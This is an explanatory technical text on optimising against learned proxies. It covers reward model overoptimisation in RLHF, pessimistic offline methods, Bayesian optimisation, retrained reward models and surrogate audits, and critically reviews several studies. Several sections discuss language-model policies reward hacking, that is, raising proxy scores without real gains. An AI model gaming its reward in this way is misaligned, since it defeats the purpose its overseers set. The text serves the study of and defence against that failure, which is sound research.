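Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to measure the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their negative result is therefore a warning about possible reward signals rather than an explanation of known failures. Random sampling is a poor test for heavy tails, because 1,000 ordinary answers will probably not include an error that occurs once in a million. An owner who suspects a heavy tail can cap the proxy score, which prevents the largest overestimates, but a policy can still exploit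 errors below the cap.

### An experiment in which restraint appeared to backfire

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that restraining a model in one stage of training can increase reward hacking (raising the proxy score without improving the true value) in the next. They trained three versions of the language model Qwen3-14B on recorded preferences with DPO, each with a different strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, and measured true performance by the share of school mathematics problems it answered correctly.

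They measured damage by the Goodhart gap, which is the proxy score minus the true score, each divided by its starting value. They summed this gap over the second stage, counting it only when it was positive.

| Strength of the first-stage penalty | Total positive gap | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rose with the penalty, and Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between the two. But three values would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no error bars or repeated runs.

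The measure is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means that true performance had risen more than the proxy score, relative to where each started. With the weakest penalty, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001 and turn a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million. The total leaves out all negative values, so it may be a poor guide to which version performed best.

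The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty makes the model's answers less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data. But the answers' entropy, a measure of their variety, was nearly the same for all three versions, and the answers from the version with the strongest penalty were slightly closer to that training data. The paper also claims to prove that a stronger penalty reduces entropy, but its derivation gives the opposite sign.

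Finally, the experiment increased the second-stage penalty along with the first-stage penalty, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the first stage. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more penalty strengths, model families and tasks. They also recommend a penalty of about 1.08, but this figure comes from fitting a three-parameter curve to three points.

The experiment is weak evidence against pessimism in general, because it did not test uncertainty penalties, conservative surrogates or limits on distance. But it raises a reasonable concern about KL penalties, which keep a policy near its reference but not necessarily near the reward model's training data. The reward models in the experiment were trained on general preference data and then used to score answers to mathematics problems. Such answers may be unlike this training data from the start, and staying near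 the reference policy does not change that.

### The cost of restraint

Restraint can also prevent real improvements. In the choice between suppliers, if the prediction for B is as likely to be too low as too high, B earns 340 euros on average and the pessimistic program gives up 40. The shop may accept this loss to avoid a bad outcome. Pessimism is easier to justify when an optimiser has picked B from thousands of candidates, because of the optimiser's curse.

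A pessimistic choice is at most 2u(x) worse than any option *x*. This is a strong guarantee when *x* is familiar and u(x) is small, but a very weak one when *x* is unfamiliar. A protein engineer who wants a sequence far better than any on record may therefore find that the guarantee is strong only for sequences that don't meet her needs.

Yu and colleagues argue for letting a policy leave the data because the recorded behaviour is often poor and the new task may differ from the recorded one. MOPO lets the policy do so where the estimated error is small, but its penalty can still be too strong. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the dataset includes examples of it. In Singh's audit of a walking robot, the uncertainty penalty may have exceeded the reward for walking.

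*SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li et al., 2024) shows that, even without a penalty, training on recorded actions can pull a new policy towards the one that collected the data. If the new policy would take a good action more often than the old one did, the recordings contain too few examples of it, so the action's reward counts for too little. In a small grid world, this pull slowed learning.

Luo and colleagues add a bonus for actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one, which is the reverse of a KL penalty towards the old policy. To limit the risk, they also lower the reward for transitions that are more common in the simulator than in the recordings. Two classifiers estimate these differences. One distinguishes real transitions from simulated ones, and the other distinguishes the new policy's actions from the old policy's. Luo and colleagues report results as good as or better than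 those of existing methods on several benchmarks. The safety of the bonus depends on how well the transition classifier detects the simulator's errors.

How much to restrain the optimiser also depends on whether the engineer can learn from a mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that searches on a fixed dataset often avoid uncertain regions, while searches that allow new experiments favour options that are both promising and uncertain. Supplier B is a poor choice for a shop that must sign a ten-year contract today, but a good candidate for a trial order.

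## Correcting the model with new data

A trial order costs the umbrella shop little and gives the owner a true value for a supplier she had no records on. If she can keep measuring during the search, she can refit the model instead of keeping it fixed. The new data come from the choices the optimiser makes, where old records are scarce and errors do the most harm.

### One round of querying and refitting

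In the shop's price problem, one round goes like this:

1. **Optimise.** The model predicts sales of 100 − 2 × price, so the program picks 25 euros, with predicted takings of 1,250.
2. **Query.** The shop charges 25 euros for a day, sells 10 umbrellas and takes 250 euros.
3. **Refit.** No straight line fits both the old records and the new one, so the analyst lets the slope change at 12 euros. Sales were 75 at 12 euros and 10 at 25, so the new model predicts 135 − 5 × price between them.
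4. **Optimise again.** Predicted takings are now highest at 13.50 euros, at about 911.

True sales also fall by about 5 for each euro added to the price just above 12 euros, so this prediction is nearly right. The analyst used data from one bad day to correct an error of 1,000 euros, but this worked only because the analyst also changed the model's form.

Small differences take far longer to measure. Daily sales vary by about 10 umbrellas, so the shop would need roughly 1,000 days at each price before the gain of 11 euros from raising the price from 12 to 13.50 euros reached twice its standard error. More generally, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that the number of measurements their method needs to rule out an option grows roughly with the square of the ratio of the noise to the option's distance from the best. An owner who will accept either of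 two nearly equal options can avoid most of these measurements.

### Bayesian optimisation

In the example, the program learned something only because the price it predicted would be best turned out to be bad. Bayesian optimisation chooses experiments partly for the information they could provide. It fits a probabilistic model, often a Gaussian process, and favours options with a high predicted value, a high uncertainty or both. One common rule picks the option with the highest mean plus two standard deviations, while a pessimistic offline method might subtract two standard deviations instead.

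The table shows both rules applied to the earlier Gaussian process for the shop's takings, with a length scale of 4 euros and one measurement of 900 euros at a price of 12 euros.

| Price | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 SD | Mean − 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 14 | 888 | 141 | 1,170 | 606 |
| 16 | 861 | 239 | 1,338 | 384 |
| 20 | 814 | 297 | 1,408 | 219 |
| 25 | 801 | 300 | 1,401 | 201 |

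The pessimistic rule keeps the price at 12 euros. The Bayesian rule sets it at 20 euros, and the shop takes only 600 euros. Refitting lowers the optimistic score at 25 euros to 1,233, but this is still the highest score, so the program tests 25 euros next. The two trial days bring in 950 euros less than two days at 12 euros would have. A later gain of 11 euros a day would repay that in about three months, so the trials make sense only if the shop can use what it learns for longer than that.

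Kim and colleagues describe offline optimisation as active learning with zero rounds of queries, and suggest combining the two approaches. An engineer can use her limited experiments to test promising but uncertain designs, then choose the final design cautiously once she has no experiments left.

### Retrained reward models

For a language model, a query is usually a pair of new answers for people to compare. *Iterated RLHF* repeatedly collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model, and optimises the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better answer. They then trained a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters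 and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round and the gold score rose, but for most versions the gains shrank after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in every version after the fourth.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest ones. This makes sense because a proxy trained only on recent answers can become wrong again about older ones. But the combined dataset was also four times as large by the last round, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of data rather than its source.

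Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but discarded earlier progress. Policies that continued from a previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a corrected reward model.

Other work updates the reward model more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and the policy in turn after every batch of 64 prompts, with a simulator in place of human raters. It reports that the performance of earlier online methods eventually collapsed, so fresh feedback alone does not guarantee stable training. Labels can also be requested selectively, as in a baseline from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) that queries the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

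### Adapting a reward model without new labels

Human comparisons are too slow to collect at every training step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that adapts the reward model without them. An ordinary reward model receives only the text of the prompt and answer, but R2M also gives it the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing that text.

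After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats them as a preferred and a rejected answer. It trains on these pairs, with an extra loss term that spreads out the scores within each group of answers. Only the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states change, so this training takes little compute.

The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred answers from a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reference answers, after a correction for length. The model started at 22.9%.

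| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Fixed, after extra training on recorded preferences | 30.5% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The result with noise suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. However, these results compare policies at the end of training, so they do not show whether quality would fall with further optimisation.

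R2M also has no outside source of correction, because its labels come from its own scores. If it rates a confident wrong answer above a correct one, the update strengthens the mistake. Ma and Zhao give an extreme example in which a surrogate ranks two options in the wrong order and a procedure counts its predictions as measurements. As the procedure adds more predictions to its data, its confidence intervals shrink, and it certifies the worse option without a single experiment. Ma and Zhao therefore allow predictions to guide training and search, but require real measurements for any conclusion about which option is best.

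### Repairing a learned simulator

The usual way to correct a learned simulator is to record more real behaviour where it is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead uses judgements of which of two simulated transitions is more realistic. These judgements have to concern realism rather than success, because someone judging success in a maze might prefer a robot that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

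If the simulator assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ to two possible next states, the method takes p₁/(p₁ + p₂) as the probability that a person would prefer the first. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for passing through the wall and 0.2 for stopping at it imply a 75% chance that a person would prefer passing through. If the label favours stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through.

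RENEW selects states for labelling more often where an ensemble of simulators disagrees, and it measures the disagreement again after each round of training. The researchers compared it with choosing states uniformly, using 1,600 labels for each method. The table gives the percentage of maze transitions that the simulator predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before repair | Uniform queries | RENEW |
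|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on uniformly chosen states raised the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. On two simple control problems with continuous states, however, uniform queries did better than RENEW in the setting that gave the lowest errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that uniform queries already covered these small problems well and that disagreement was a less reliable sign of error there.

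Each preference carries little information. When the researchers trained simulators from scratch, they used a million preferences, compared with 1,000 observed transitions for ordinary training. Training on preferences gave a similar error to ordinary training in Sokoban and a much lower error in a sliding-tile puzzle.

A program with access to the true next state supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how well people would label the data. People can easily see that a robot has passed through a wall, but they may not notice that a simulator gives the robot's feet slightly too much grip. The study also measured prediction error rather than how well policies performed, and Singh's audit of a walking robot found that better short-range predictions could lead to worse policies.

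### Auditing a surrogate before relying on it

An engineer may eventually want to accept a surrogate's choices without testing each one. Ma and Zhao propose an audit that measures the surrogate's own picks:

1. Draw a pool of candidates in the same way as in the planned search, for instance 100 designs.
2. Let the surrogate pick the design with the highest predicted value, and measure only that one.
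3. Repeat with new pools until there are 120 measurements.
4. Sort the measured values and use the 12th smallest as a floor.

With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future picks will have a true value below the floor. If more than 20% did, at least 24 of the 120 measured picks would fall below it on average, but the floor is set so that no more than 11 do. The proof bounds the chance of such a low count at 5%, and the exact probability is well under 1%, so the guarantee is conservative. The guarantee holds for any kind of surrogate, but the floor may be too low to be useful.

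An audit of randomly chosen designs can miss the ones a surrogate badly overrates. If one design in 1,000 is badly overrated, there is an 89% chance that 120 random tests will include none of them. Yet when the surrogate is used to pick one design from each pool of 100, up to 9.5% of the picks could be overrated. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, two surrogates of the same type overrated about 25% of random designs. When they were used to pick from pools of 1,000, one surrogate's picks were never overrated and the other's always were.

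The researchers tested the audit on neural-network designs whose accuracy was already known. All 12 surrogates met the guarantee, with 3% to 10% of picks below the floor. Finding designs in the top 1% took 25 times fewer measurements than random search, not counting the 120 for the audit and 200 for training. Including those, it took 6 times fewer measurements to find 25 designs and 14 times fewer to find 100. Bayesian optimisation would be a fairer comparison, because it should need fewer measurements than random search. All three of the main test problems involved tuning or designing machine-learning models, so it is uncertain how many measurements the method would save in a laboratory.

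A stronger guarantee requires many more measurements. To guarantee that the design selected using the surrogate is close to the best in its pool of 100 at least 90% of the time, their audit needs about 6,000 measurements, even if it finds no failures. They prove that no other audit can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

The best way to choose further measurements depends on the problem. In artificial tests where the researchers had added overestimates to perfect predictions, correcting predictions from the highest down restored the stronger guarantee after 50 to 530 measurements. Correcting random ones did not restore it within 6,400. But when they trained a surrogate from scratch on a hard problem, always measuring the candidates it predicted to be best took 1,800 training labels to reach the guarantee, while random sampling took 600. Those candidates clustered in one region, which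 left the surrogate's errors elsewhere uncorrected.

### Slow labels, rare failures and new errors

All of these methods need feedback, which in some fields is slow, expensive or dangerous to obtain. A drug designer may have to wait for a clinical trial, and a company that builds self-driving cars can't deliberately collect many near-crashes. Having people compare simulated transitions avoids the danger, but it corrects only the errors they can see.

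Small samples also miss rare failures. Even a passed audit allows up to 20% of picks to fall below the floor, by any amount. This may be acceptable for a chemist who tests her final candidates anyway, but not for someone choosing the controller of an aircraft.

Refitting can also leave many errors for the next search to find. If a surrogate greatly overrates 100 designs and the engineer corrects the top ten, the optimiser moves on to the other 90, and the refit may have created new errors elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and the reward model evaluating it can adapt to each other and end up sharing blind spots. When people react to the system's choices, retraining also changes the data it learns from.

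An audit applies only to the surrogate and the source of candidates that the engineer tested. Ma and Zhao therefore require a new audit whenever she refits the surrogate or changes how she generates candidates. In their tests, a new audit of 120 measurements restored the guarantee each time the task or the source of candidates had changed. But if a laboratory that can run 200 experiments a month refitted its surrogate every month, it would have only 80 left for learning.
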